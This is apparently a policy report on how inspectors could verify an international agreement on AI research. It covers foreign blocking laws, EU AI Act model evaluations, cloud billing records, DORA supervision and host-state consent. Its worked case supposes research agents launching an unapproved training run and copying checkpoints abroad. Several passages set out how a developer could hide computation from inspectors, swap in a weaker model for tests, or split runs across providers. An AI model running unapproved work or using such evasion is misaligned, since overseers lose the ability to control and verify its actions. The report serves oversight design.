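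The objection about control seems right. If helping the police once counts as proof of control, subsidiaries have a reason to stop helping, and the lawyer suggests they should now refuse. It would be bad if AI developers drew the same conclusion, because inspectors will rely heavily on staff who know where the records are.

Canada has since charged both companies with failing to comply and with obstruction of justice, as OVHcloud (2026) confirmed on 31 July. Both say they will contest the charges. According to OVHcloud, French authorities had said they could process a treaty request within weeks. Canada was still trying to enforce its order 27 months after issuing it. OVHcloud is an interested party, but these dates suggest that cooperation between governments can be faster than enforcing an order directly when the people who control the records are abroad.

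### Laws that forbid the company to answer

The French law that OVHcloud cited is a blocking law, passed in 1968 and strengthened in 1980. It forbids anyone to request or disclose economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information for use as evidence in foreign proceedings, except under a treaty. Offenders risk six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, or €90,000 for a company.

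French prosecutors have almost never used the country's blocking statute. In the best-known conviction, French courts fined a lawyer €10,000 for seeking information for American litigation, a penalty upheld in 2007. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that the statute does not stop American courts from ordering a French company to produce evidence, although judges should weigh France's interests. In the OVHcloud case, Perkins-McVey accepted that the statute applied but gave it little weight because she saw no real risk of prosecution.

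Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Serious breaches can bring fines of up to five million yuan and the loss of a business licence. In April 2026 China added rules against what it considers unlawful foreign jurisdiction. It applied them to the EU's investigation of the Chinese company Nuctech on 15 May, when the Ministry of Justice declared that nobody may comply with or aid the EU's investigative measures, according to Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into Chinese company constitutes unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026).

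This undercuts part of the 2024 order. The president had faulted Nuctech for showing neither a specific conflict with Chinese law nor a refused request for permission. A company in the same position could now produce a government announcement that names its case. The court could still argue that the company chose to trade in Europe, but it would be asking the company's staff to take a much more concrete risk.

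China issued a second prohibition on 19 August 2026, covering the Commission's review of a takeover by the online retailer JD.com. *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe*, from the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry objected to demands for extensive and unnecessary information located in China. The same newspaper's *EU approval of JD.com-Ceconomy acquisition shows dialogue works* reports that the Commission still approved the takeover, with conditions, on 3 November. The approval does not prove that JD.com handed over the disputed data, but the company had a strong reason to keep negotiating because only the Commission could grant it. An AI developer that needed approval for its next training run would be in a similar position.

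When one state orders a company to disclose records and another forbids it, the company has several options, including asking the second state for permission. *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation*, a note on Nuctech by the law firm A&O Shearman, concludes that Chinese companies may have to do this or risk sanctions on both sides. Since 2022, a French government office, SISSE, has given companies an opinion within a month on whether France's blocking law applies.

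The company can also ask the state that wants the records to withdraw or narrow its order. American judges weigh the importance of the evidence, how specific the request is, whether the information is available another way, and each country's interests. The e-Evidence Regulation lets a company object based on the law of a country outside the EU. The CLOUD Act's procedure is much narrower, because it covers only conflicts with the laws of countries that have signed an agreement with the United States. Companies often offer a compromise, such as redacted records or a request through official channels. If none of this works, the company has to choose which country's penalty to face.

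When judges discount a blocking law because nobody enforces it, they give the state that passed it a reason to start enforcing it. The same could easily happen with AI, especially if a host state saw inspections as a way for a rival to read its companies' research.

However, the French and Chinese laws both leave room for a treaty. The French prohibition applies subject to international agreements, and Article 36 requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties that China has joined. An AI agreement could therefore state that a company answering an inspector's request has the approval of every member state. This would protect the developer's staff in States A, B and C, but it would not affect a blocking law in State D.

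### Testing a model without visiting anyone

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose AI model without having to visit a data center or office. These models can do many different tasks, and include the ones behind chatbots. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act when the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole.

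The Commission can request access to the model through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) or by other technical means, including access to source code. It may appoint independent experts to test the model. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and a deadline. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could begin enforcing these rules.

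Remote testing appeals to treaty inspectors because nobody has to find the machines first. If the developer in State A provides a connection to its model, evaluators can test whether the model writes training code or plans experiments unaided, whichever region it runs in. They would not see other cloud tenants' work, and the developer would not have to share the model's parameters.

Such a test shows what a model can do when evaluators ask, but not what the developer has been using it for. The evaluators also have to trust that they are testing the model they asked for, because a developer could connect them to an older or weaker version and its answers might not reveal the switch. The developer could commit to a fingerprint of each checkpoint, but someone would still have to confirm that the machine answering the questions had loaded the right one.

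Article 92 is also too narrow for an agreement on automated research. The Act applies to foreign developers if they place a model on the EU market, but it largely exempts research, testing and development before that point. A developer could use a model to run its internal research for months without selling it to anyone, and the agreement would most need to cover that period.

### What an inspector could learn from the office in State A

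If the agreement gives inspectors the right to open whatever the developer can open, then in the worked case an employee in State A could log in and show them the records of the unapproved training run in State C and the checkpoints in States C and D.

The inspectors don't need to copy most of these records. Staff can run searches while the inspectors watch, which would let the developer protect trade secrets under managed access. If the inspectors need more time with the material, the agreement could let them continue elsewhere, as the Commission did in Brussels. A legal hold like the one the Commission requested for Nuctech's mailboxes would have to be in place first.

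| Question | What the office in State A can supply | What would need confirmation from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person approve the run? | Approval records and the agent's transcript | That nobody altered the records afterwards |
| How much computing did it use? | The developer's job scheduler | The provider's billing records and the chips in State C |
| What model came out of it? | The checkpoint and a chance to test it | That the file came from this run, and that no other copies exist |
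| Were there other runs? | Every account the developer declares | Accounts under other names or with other providers |

The missing confirmation matters most for quantities. The developer's 4,000 chips can supply 96,000 chip-hours a day. If it deleted every trace of the jobs on 1,000 of them, its records would show 3,000 chips and 72,000 chip-hours. Those figures would be consistent with each other, so inspectors could miss the gap however long they studied them. The provider's bill or a count of the machines the developer rents in State C would reveal it.

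Records can also be authentic but incomplete. Keeping a copy that agents cannot change would stop them from tampering with their transcripts, but the copy would contain only what the developer's software had recorded.

A developer could remove its State A office's access to the checkpoints by changing permissions or by giving the encryption keys to an affiliate in State D. Nuctech's defence of its freedom to structure its own systems shows that companies will resist rules about this. An agreement should nevertheless require every covered project to name an office in a member state from which staff can open all of its records, and to keep that access working. Otherwise, because inspectors could open only what the office can open, developers would have a reason to limit the office's access.

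In all these cases the powers belong to a state, or to the EU acting for its members, and they work because the company has staff, customers or money within reach. An international inspectorate has no such power over a company, so State A would have to pass a law requiring the developer to answer the inspectors, with penalties imposed by its own courts. State B would have to do the same for the provider's headquarters.

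Powers based on a company's nationality could reach many data centers, though unevenly. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, found that American companies operated 18% of 775 data center projects outside the United States. Those projects accounted for 48% of total investment, which the study uses as a rough measure of computing capacity. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects, representing 5% of investment, though these figures are probably too low because public information about China is scarce. The data ends in 2024, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects. They caution that a legal claim over an operator does not guarantee control, which depends on enforcement, existing agreements and whether the company cooperates.

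## Compelling the cloud provider to cooperate

An inspector in the developer's office sees only what the developer chose to record. The cloud provider keeps its own separate records, mainly for billing, and controls access to the data hall. In the worked case, the provider is based in State B. It owns the chips the developer rents in State C and runs the storage in State D, so it could help inspectors in both C and D.

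### What a provider can hand over

Heim and colleagues describe four roles that a provider could play in AI regulation. It can secure models against theft, keep records, verify customers' claims about their work, and enforce rules by cutting off customers who break them. Governments already give other companies similar duties. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to carry some of them, and banks report suspicious payments.

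Inspectors would mostly want the records. The table applies Heim and colleagues' assessment of these records to the worked case.

| What the provider holds | What it would show about the developer | Whether the customer can falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, login addresses | Who rents the 4,000 chips | Much of it, unless someone checks |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | How much capacity it had, and when | Almost impossible, because the bill depends on it |
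| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the chips were working on one model together | Partly, by making the job run less efficiently |
| Load on each chip (some providers) | How hard the chips were working | Partly, in the same way |
| Code, data and settings | What the agents were building | Providers do not normally collect this |

Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster. In the worked case the meter would show a large file going to State D every six hours, even if the provider could not open it.

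The provider can also let inspectors into the building. Its staff know which racks the developer rents, so they could take inspectors to those 4,000 chips and keep them away from the other tenants' 16,000. The provider can also preserve evidence by copying the account's files and logs before the developer hears about the inspection. But a developer that holds its own encryption keys could destroy them, making the copies unreadable, so an order to preserve evidence would have to reach both companies at about the same time.

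A provider can estimate how much computation a customer used by multiplying the number of rented chips by their top speed, the hours of use and an assumed efficiency. For the developer's 4,000 chips over eight hours, the estimate is about 10²³ operations, the size of the large unapproved run in the earlier test. This figure covers everything the chips did, so it is an upper limit for any single job. Counters on the chips and power readings can make the estimate more accurate.

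A developer could get around a limit on total computation by training a model partly with one provider, then copying the checkpoint to another and continuing there. A run banned under MIRI's draft agreement takes just under three days on the developer's 4,000 chips, so if the developer spent a day and a half with each of two providers, neither would see a banned run. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend recording the rate of computation as well as the total, since both providers would notice a customer using 4,000 chips at once.

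Software can also help identify what kind of job is running. In one set of experiments, it identified AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that it would be as accurate in commercial data centers, where software and hardware vary more and customers may disguise their work. Even at 95% accuracy, a provider that checked 1,000 large jobs a week would misclassify about 50.

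None of these methods would show an inspector what encrypted work is for, which also limits enforcement. Providers can easily suspend an account, but cannot block one forbidden model without seeing the customer's code. In the worked case, the provider could stop all the developer's work in State C, but could not pick out the runs that no human approved. If every job had to carry the number of a registered project, as suggested earlier, the provider could at least refuse jobs without one.

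### Home-state laws and host-state licences

The provider's home state has the widest power because it can give orders to the whole company. State B could require its cloud companies to check who their customers are, keep job records for a fixed period, freeze accounts on request and hand over records stored abroad. It could also require them to lock the checkpoint copies in State D, perhaps within minutes and without anyone entering the country. State D is outside the agreement, so this may be the members' best way to act on the copies if the developer in State A refuses to help. State D could still forbid the provider's local subsidiary from obeying.

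This approach fails when the provider is not State B's company, and some governments are deliberately arranging that. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the examples of Bleu, a French cloud venture with Microsoft, and a partnership between Google Cloud and the German company T-Systems. European governments want American cloud technology to operate under local law. If these arrangements work as intended, an American order to a parent company would be much less useful.

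The host state could instead license the data center and make inspection a condition of the licence. Few states already have such a licence. Cullen International (2026), a regulatory research firm, compared 14 jurisdictions and found that only China and Thailand require data centers or cloud providers to hold a national licence, not counting planning and environmental permits. The 14 included Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, which are four of the five countries in the American chip rule.

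A state without a licensing system could start from other records. The EU, for example, already requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, which gives officials a list of buildings. But a host state's rules apply only within its borders, and a provider may run its control plane from another country. Host states also compete for investment, so a government may worry that adding an inspection clause will send the next data center to a neighbouring country.

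### Clauses in private contracts

A provider can write its own rules into customer contracts. It could require developers to register large training runs and allow outside audits, and suspend those who refuse. No legislature has to act, and the terms can apply in every region.

The agreement between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, shows how much a contract can do. It accompanied Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, and the American and Emirati governments helped to negotiate it. The companies promised to follow American export law and prevent the diversion of technology. According to Chavez, a joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter to check compliance. The agreement provides for financial penalties, and disputes go to arbitration in London, so Microsoft does not have to rely on Emirati courts.

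However, the contract appears to cover only the Microsoft-run systems inside G42's data centers, and the companies have not published its text. Outside inspectors would have no right to enforce it unless it named them.

Providers' commercial interest is a bigger weakness. A provider that reports a customer may lose its business, and contracts as large as Anthropic's would be hard to give up. Some providers also own shares in the developers they supply. Heim and colleagues warn that these providers and developers have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports, and suggest scrutinizing them more closely and protecting whistleblowers. An agreement should therefore require the clauses by law and let inspectors enforce them, instead of relying on providers to do so.

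### Export licences and on-site reviews

The state whose companies supply the chips can attach licence conditions to the sale to try to keep some control over the chips after export. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) compares selling chips with renting them out. A provider can cut off a rented machine at any moment, but a seller has almost no control over a chip once it has left the country.

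In 2024 the US Commerce Department extended its Validated End User scheme to data centers. Foreign operators approved in advance can receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, they must report on their use of the chips and allow on-site reviews by American officials. This is the closest existing arrangement to inspections of foreign AI data centers, though operators accept it because they want to buy chips, not because a treaty requires it.

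Few operators seem to have joined the scheme. As of October 2025, Chavez had found no sign that any Gulf operator had the status, and the older version of the scheme had only covered sites in China and India. Operators may prefer to negotiate their own deals, or the requirements may be too strict. Chavez also notes that the scheme would not necessarily let officials see how an operator divides its computing or how its customers train models.

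Individual licences can also include inspection rights. Under a preliminary deal reported in 2025, the United Arab Emirates could receive up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, 400,000 for American companies operating there and 100,000 for G42. Chavez expected the licences to require usage logs, audits and American inspections, but the two governments were still negotiating.

The United States backs these conditions with a threat to stop supplying chips. The threat works on an operator that is still expanding, but much less well on one that already has the chips it needs, since revoking a licence does not remove installed chips. Chavez also describes a slower problem he calls drift. An operator with 100,000 licensed chips adds a few thousand more, then extra power, then another building. Each step looks minor, but the site ends up far larger than the one officials approved.

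An export licence also serves the interests of the country that issued it. American reviewers would look for chips diverted to China and might not care about an unapproved training run by an American developer. An international agreement would need the supplier states to promise to sell chips only to operators that admit the treaty's own inspectors.

### Checking who rents the chips

These measures help little if the provider does not know who its customer is. In 2023 Heim and Egan proposed bank-style identity checks only for customers who rent very large amounts of computing. Providers would also tell the government every six months how much computing they had sold to each part of the world, which could reveal many small purchases that add up to a large amount.

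In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule would have carried out a 2021 presidential order and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and the proposal appears never to have become a final rule.

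By late 2026 the closest American measure was the customer check reportedly included in the November chip rule. The check is attached to an export licence, so it applies only where American chips are going.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have covered domestic customers as well. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down the machines those customers were using. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

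Customers can evade identity checks by renting through a shell company or a reseller, or by splitting orders among several providers to stay under the threshold, a practice banks call structuring. Heim and Egan suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets providers find customers that appear on more than one provider's list without revealing the rest of their lists to each other.

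The threshold also has to suit the agreement. A rule based on training runs of 10²⁶ operations would not cover the developer in the worked case, because its 4,000 chips would need most of a year to perform that many. A threshold based on the number of chips a customer rents at once would cover it.

### How the EU supervises banks' cloud providers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is the nearest working model for inspecting cloud providers. European banks and insurers depend on a few technology companies, and a serious failure at one could interrupt payments across the continent. DORA therefore lets financial supervisors examine these companies directly.

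The EU's three financial supervisory authorities use information from customers to identify critical technology providers. Every bank, insurer or investment firm has to keep a register of its technology contracts. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities collected these registers, assessed with national supervisors which providers were critical, and then gave those companies a chance to object. The criteria include how much damage a failure would cause and how hard the provider would be to replace.

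The authorities published the first list on 18 November 2025. Its 19 companies include cloud, data center and network providers, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them. All three also supply Anthropic, so European officials already have inspection powers over companies that hold evidence about a frontier developer. However, officials may use those powers only to protect the financial sector.

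Similar registers could provide a useful check for AI. If developers listed all their providers and providers listed all their large customers, inspectors could compare the lists. In the worked case, a second account missing from the developer's list would appear on the provider's, at least if the customer had used its real name.

For each critical provider, one of the three authorities acts as Lead Overseer. It can demand documents, question staff and enter premises, with help from a joint examination team that includes national supervisors. Inside the EU it can also seal rooms and records during an inspection.

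Under the European Union's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer*, a provider that refuses information or an inspection has at least 30 days to comply. After that it faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. The maximum total is about 0.5% of a year's turnover, or $500 million for a company with annual sales of $100 billion. A cloud provider might accept that penalty to protect a customer worth far more. The 30-day wait is also much too long for an AI inspection, because a customer can delete its files quickly.

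The penalties do not apply to a provider that ignores the Lead Overseer's recommendations. Instead, national supervisors assess what the provider has done about the recommendations, as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024) sets out. As a last resort, they can order banks to suspend or end their contracts with the provider. Losing its European financial customers could cost a large provider more than the penalties.

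An AI agreement could use the same threat. If a provider refused to cooperate with inspectors, State A could forbid its own developers from renting from that provider. The threat would work best against providers with many customers in member states, and hardly at all against a provider with none.

### Audit rights in every bank's contract

DORA also requires banks' technology contracts to name the regions or countries where the provider will run the service and store the data, and to make the provider give notice before changing them. For important functions, the contract must give the bank, its auditors and its supervisor the right to inspect the provider and copy relevant documents, and must require the provider to cooperate fully.

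The location clause would be valuable for AI because it makes the provider keep an up-to-date list of places, which an agreed site diagram could not easily supply. In the worked case, the contract would have named State D before the first checkpoint went there. DORA requires this clause but does not require providers to keep data in the EU, as the European Union's *Preamble 81 To 90, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* explains.

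Providers have less to fear from DORA than they would from an AI inspection. A bank supervisor checks whether the provider patches its systems and can recover from a fire, which the provider wants too. An AI inspector would be looking for evidence against one of the provider's customers. DORA is a useful model for writing inspection powers over a cloud company, but it is weaker evidence that a provider would cooperate willingly with an AI inspection.

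The record of inspections is also short. When ESMA announced the first 19 companies in November 2025, it described the examinations as still to come. In a July 2025 guide, the European Supervisory Authorities (2025) note that they may revise their methods as they gain experience. The case for copying DORA therefore depends mostly on its text.

### Inspecting premises outside the EU

Many of the providers are American, and some systems that European banks use are outside Europe. DORA first requires critical providers from outside the EU to have a subsidiary there. A&L Goodbody's *Key observations regarding the designation of international ICT third party service providers* explains that such a provider must set one up within 12 months to keep its EU financial customers. A company already in the EU cannot avoid designation by moving away.

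The Lead Overseer may look abroad only if the subsidiary and the premises in the EU cannot give it what it needs. The European Union's *Exercise of the powers of the Lead Overseer outside the Union* (2022), which is DORA's Article 36, then sets four conditions:

- The inspection must be necessary for the Lead Overseer's work.
- It must relate directly to services for financial companies in the EU.
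- The provider must consent.
- The host country's authority must have received official notice and raised no objection.

If these conditions are met, the Lead Overseer can visit any premises used to serve EU financial companies, including offices. But it cannot use some of its powers outside the EU.

| Power | Inside the EU | Outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Enter premises | Yes | Yes, under the four conditions |
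| Examine and copy records | Yes | Yes, under the four conditions |
| Interview people who agree to talk | Yes | Yes, under the four conditions |
| Summon the provider's representatives to explain | Yes | No |
| Request records of telephone and data traffic | Yes | No |
| Seal premises or records | Yes | No |

The lack of traffic records and sealing would probably hamper an AI inspector most. Traffic records would show where checkpoints went, and sealing would stop anyone from removing or altering evidence during the visit.

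The authorities must also make cooperation arrangements with their counterparts abroad, covering how the host country communicates its agreement and whether one of its officials may join the inspection. These arrangements are not legally binding. It is easier to require only that the host not object than to ask it to approve each visit, though a host government could still refuse.

If an inspection abroad is impossible, the Lead Overseer decides based on the available facts and documents. It must explain what it could not check and take that gap into account in its recommendations. This resembles the rule in the EU's subsidy investigations described earlier, and it gives a provider some reason to agree to an inspection. A similar rule for AI could also put pressure on the developer. If a provider refused to open the data center in State C, inspectors could treat the developer's account there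 as undeclared, and State A could withhold approval for the developer's next training run. The developer would then have a strong reason to choose providers that cooperate.

### How far a provider's nationality reaches

DORA's reach depends on a company's customers. An agreement could instead depend on the provider's nationality, so it matters which countries' companies run the world's data centers. The best available estimate for data centers outside the United States comes from a study of 775 projects by Richardson and colleagues. American companies operated projects accounting for 48% of the investment value, and Chinese companies 5%. Among projects described as AI projects, the American share was 56%.

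In 2024, the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any sovereign computing projects, such as data centers or supercomputers. They followed up with ordinary searches and industry databases, and reviewed every entry by hand. They found existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion in total. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or supplied cloud services there.

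This method has several weaknesses. The question was about sovereign projects, so the method may have missed ordinary commercial data centers. Some of the projects may never open, and many entries had no published value. Projects with no identified operator make up 36% of the total value. Excluding them raises the American share to about 75%, but nobody knows whether the unidentified operators resemble the known ones.

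"Operator" also covers very different companies. The list of likely operators included Equinix, which mainly rents out space, power and connections in its buildings. Such a landlord can let an inspector into the hall but may know little about the jobs on its tenants' machines. At the Norwegian site described earlier, an inspector might need help from both Bitdeer and Volta.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's computing the United States could claim some authority over. They put the share located in the United States at 54% and add 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives 76%. They call this a rough approximation. The 54% comes from a count of very large "hyperscale" data centers, so the sum combines two kinds of data. It may also be too high because China publishes little about its own data centers.

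Even so, an agreement that bound American providers would probably reach a large share of the rented AI computing outside China, though its coverage would be uneven. Chinese companies were the only identified operators in eight countries, and India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa each had more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. There the agreement would depend on the host state or a local company. In Saudi Arabia, the AI company HUMAIN plans to operate its own Nvidia machines, so Washington would still control export licences but would have no American operator to instruct.

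Relying on nationality would also give the United States much more influence than any other member, since most of the companies receiving orders would be American. China would be unlikely to accept that, and other governments would have another reason to build their own clouds. Home states could reduce this problem by promising in advance to forward the inspectorate's requests, which would leave Washington less freedom to decide which cases to pursue.

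### Other tenants' secrets

Providers will object that they cannot open their systems without exposing other customers, whose contracts may promise confidentiality.

DORA has several provisions that limit the effect on a provider's other customers. A provider can offer another form of assurance when an audit would affect other clients' rights. The Lead Overseer must try to avoid disrupting customers outside the financial sector, and the provider has 30 days to explain how a recommendation would affect those customers before it is issued. EU banking guidelines also allow several banks to share one audit, which reduces the number of people entering the data hall.

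For AI, inspectors could limit their requests to one customer's account. Billing records, job logs and traffic totals are already tied to particular accounts, so a provider can separate them fairly easily. An inspector investigating a developer would then receive nothing about the other tenants except, perhaps, how much of the building they occupy. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, instead of sending all their data to a government.

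Governments could still misuse the channel. Heim and colleagues note that China's 2017 intelligence law obliges Chinese companies to help with intelligence work. They also cite American surveillance orders that covered more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. A foreign developer might reasonably fear that an inspector's request actually came from a spy agency. Confidential computing would reduce that risk because the provider would have less to hand over, but inspectors would also learn less. An agreement would have to specify which records providers must always be able to read, probably at least billing and job records.

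### Customers who move away

Heim and colleagues warn that rules in one country could push customers, and eventually providers, to places with weaker oversight. They compare this to how Ireland attracted companies with its low taxes. A state that doubts the risks of AI might advertise its lack of inspectors.

Large customers cannot move quickly. Anthropic's largest contracts run well into the 2030s, and a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of chips that other customers also want. Small projects, including groups of several hundred research agents, can move in an afternoon.

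DORA reaches cloud providers by regulating their customers. An EU bank remains under supervision wherever its cloud provider is, so the provider has to accept oversight if it wants the bank's business. Similarly, State A could allow its developers to rent large amounts of computing only from providers that have accepted inspection. If the developer in the worked case moved its agents to an uninspected provider in State D, it would break State A's law even though inspectors couldn't visit the new machines. Inspectors would first have to learn of the move from staff, payments or a sudden drop in the developer's use of its old provider.

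When the developer and the provider are both outside the agreement, the remaining way to put pressure on them is through their access to chips. Heim and colleagues describe a "club" in which only countries that apply the oversight rules can buy advanced chips. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project that reported which chips it used, so supplier states could put real pressure on newcomers. They would have less influence over a provider that already has enough chips, and the club might weaken as China's own chips improve.

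## Obtaining the host state's consent

Laws, licences and contracts can make a company willing to open its data hall, but inspectors also need permission from the state where the hall is located, because the company can consent only for itself.

### Why a willing company is not enough

An inspector sent under a treaty carries out official acts, and a state decides which officials may act on its territory. Swiss law is unusually explicit about this, as Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code sets a penalty of up to three years in prison for performing an official act for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission. An American lawyer who questions even a willing witness in Zurich for a US trial can break this law, because the offence is against Switzerland, not the witness.

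METR's staff reviewed Anthropic's data at the company's invitation, and they could tour a rented hall in Norway if the operator agreed. Private visitors like these can ask questions, but they cannot compel answers or seal a room. The host state has to agree to a treaty inspection because a treaty inspector could do both.

A state can consent to inspections in advance, usually by joining a treaty, or visit by visit. A state that consents in advance accepts every inspection that fits the agreed terms, so turning inspectors away is a breach. Otherwise, it can refuse a visit without breaking a promise. The EU's rules for inspecting cloud providers abroad work visit by visit, since the host country can object each time.

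Whether a state consents to each visit or in advance matters more for inspecting files than for inspecting machines. A request for a single visit goes to a ministry, which may consult the operator, and a customer who hears of it can delete a checkpoint in seconds. Nobody can quietly remove 4,000 chips that quickly. Consent for each visit could therefore be enough for counting chips, but inspectors who want records would need consent in advance.

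Domestic law can also narrow what a state has promised. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges members to admit inspectors, but the American law that implements it, passed in 1998, allows the President to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. It also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. Arms-control specialists have criticised both provisions, partly because other members can copy them. Members of an AI agreement would be tempted to write similar exceptions, and the agreement could usefully require them to show one another their implementing laws before inspections begin.

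### Five countries that hosted American missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 8 December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The American missiles, or the bases built for them, were in Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain. None of these countries was a party to the treaty, but Soviet inspectors would have to enter all five.

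Three days later the five countries signed a separate agreement with the United States in Brussels, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1987). In it, they consented in advance to every inspection the treaty allowed on their territory. They could not pick the day or ask the Soviet Union for its reasons. They might learn only an hour before the team left the airport which base the inspectors wanted to see.

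The hosts kept some smaller rights. They could object to an inspector only if that person had committed a crime in, or been expelled from, the host country or the United States. They could help examine the team's equipment, choose its route to the base and nominate someone for the escort. They could also have an inspector who broke the rules removed from the list. The United States promised not to accept changes to the inspection rules that directly affected the hosts unless they agreed.

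Under the agreement, the hosts took on no duties toward the Soviet Union, and the United States remained "fully responsible" to it for the American bases. If Italian police had stopped a Soviet team at the gate, the Soviet Union would have complained to the United States, which would have had to resolve the matter with Italy. The consent lasted 13 years, as long as the treaty's inspections. The Soviet Union needed similar permission from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where it kept some of its missiles.

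An AI agreement between a few leading states could copy this arrangement, with each state obtaining consent from the countries that host its companies' chips. But the American case was easier in two ways. The five hosts were military allies of the United States, and the bases held American equipment under American command, so an inspection exposed few of the hosts' own secrets. A data hall in State C, by contrast, may hold a local bank's records next to the developer's chips. The United States also owned the missiles, whereas State A does not own the machines its developer rents and can only give orders to the developer.

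### When the host joins the treaty too

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers inspections of one member state's facilities on another member's territory. In the U.S. Department of State's text of the inspection rules, the host state is the one where the facilities are located. The state they belong to is the "inspected State Party", and it has the rights and duties of the inspected side even though the visit takes place abroad. The host must help the inspectors get in and do their work. The OPCW notifies both states at the same time, so neither can warn the other.

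Both states must also accept the inspectors. A member of the OPCW can reject anyone on its inspector list in advance, without giving a reason, but cannot remove anyone from the team after receiving notice of an inspection. Each additional state can reduce the number of inspectors acceptable to all. If States A, B and C each independently rejected a fifth of the names, only about half the list could work on the whole case. An AI agreement should therefore limit the grounds for objecting, as the INF agreement did.

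Under the rules, a member with a facility in a non-member state must take "all necessary measures" to get inspectors admitted and, if it fails, must show that it tried. The same applies to a place on a member's own territory that a non-member controls. These duties are weak, because a state can satisfy them by showing that it sent letters requesting access, but they do give inspectors a government to complain to.

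Under the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, when a base held only a foreign state's equipment, that state took the role of the inspected side. Where two armies shared a base, each took that role for its own equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* explains that the United States had no territory in the treaty's zone, so it always took part in inspections on another state's territory.

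| | INF basing agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention | Conventional forces treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who escorts | American officials, with a host nominee if the host wants one | The inspected state and, if it wishes, the host | Both states, unless they agree otherwise |
| Who may refuse a visit | Nobody, if it fits the treaty's terms | Nobody, if it fits the convention's terms | Nobody at declared sites; the inspected side may refuse a challenge inspection |
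| Who answers for a breach | The United States | The inspected state, with a duty on the host to help | The state that owns the equipment |

The conventional forces treaty also lets inspectors enter premises that another state uses by agreement only if that state's representative is with the escort, according to the Federation of American Scientists' text of the protocol. An AI agreement should avoid this rule, because a state could keep a building closed by sending nobody. Providers will probably ask for something similar, since they don't like unaccompanied strangers near their customers' machines. An agreement could give the provider a fixed time to send someone, after which the inspectors would go in with the host's officials.

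A 1999 revision of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe would have required the host state's consent for the forces themselves. The OSCE text allowed a state's equipment on another member's territory only under international law and with either the host's explicit consent, given in advance and still in effect, or a UN Security Council resolution. The revision never entered into force because NATO members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia left the original treaty in 2023.

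None of these rules quite fits a private company. A missile or tank abroad belongs to a government, so the second state to hold responsible is obvious. Under the chemical rules, State C is responsible for opening a private factory on its territory to inspectors, whoever owns it. Copied directly into an AI agreement, the chemical rules would make State C answer for the developer's whole operation there, although State C knows least about the research. The drafters would have to add that the developer's home state is also responsible for chips the developer rents abroad.

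### Audit firms in China

Those treaties assume that the host wants to cooperate. In two recent cases, China had refused inspectors for years, and the United States got them in by threatening Chinese companies' access to something they valued.

After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, wherever the firms are. China would not allow full inspections. It took the position that the audit firms' working papers might contain state secrets, and a securities law in force since March 2020 bars foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly in China. The PCAOB is legally a private nonprofit corporation, but China treated its inspectors as foreign officials.

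The position changed after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted in 2020 that it had invented about $300 million of sales. That December, President Trump signed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required American exchanges to stop trading a company's shares if a foreign authority prevented the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that it could not fully inspect audit firms based in mainland China and Hong Kong, which put well over 100 listed companies at risk of a trading ban.

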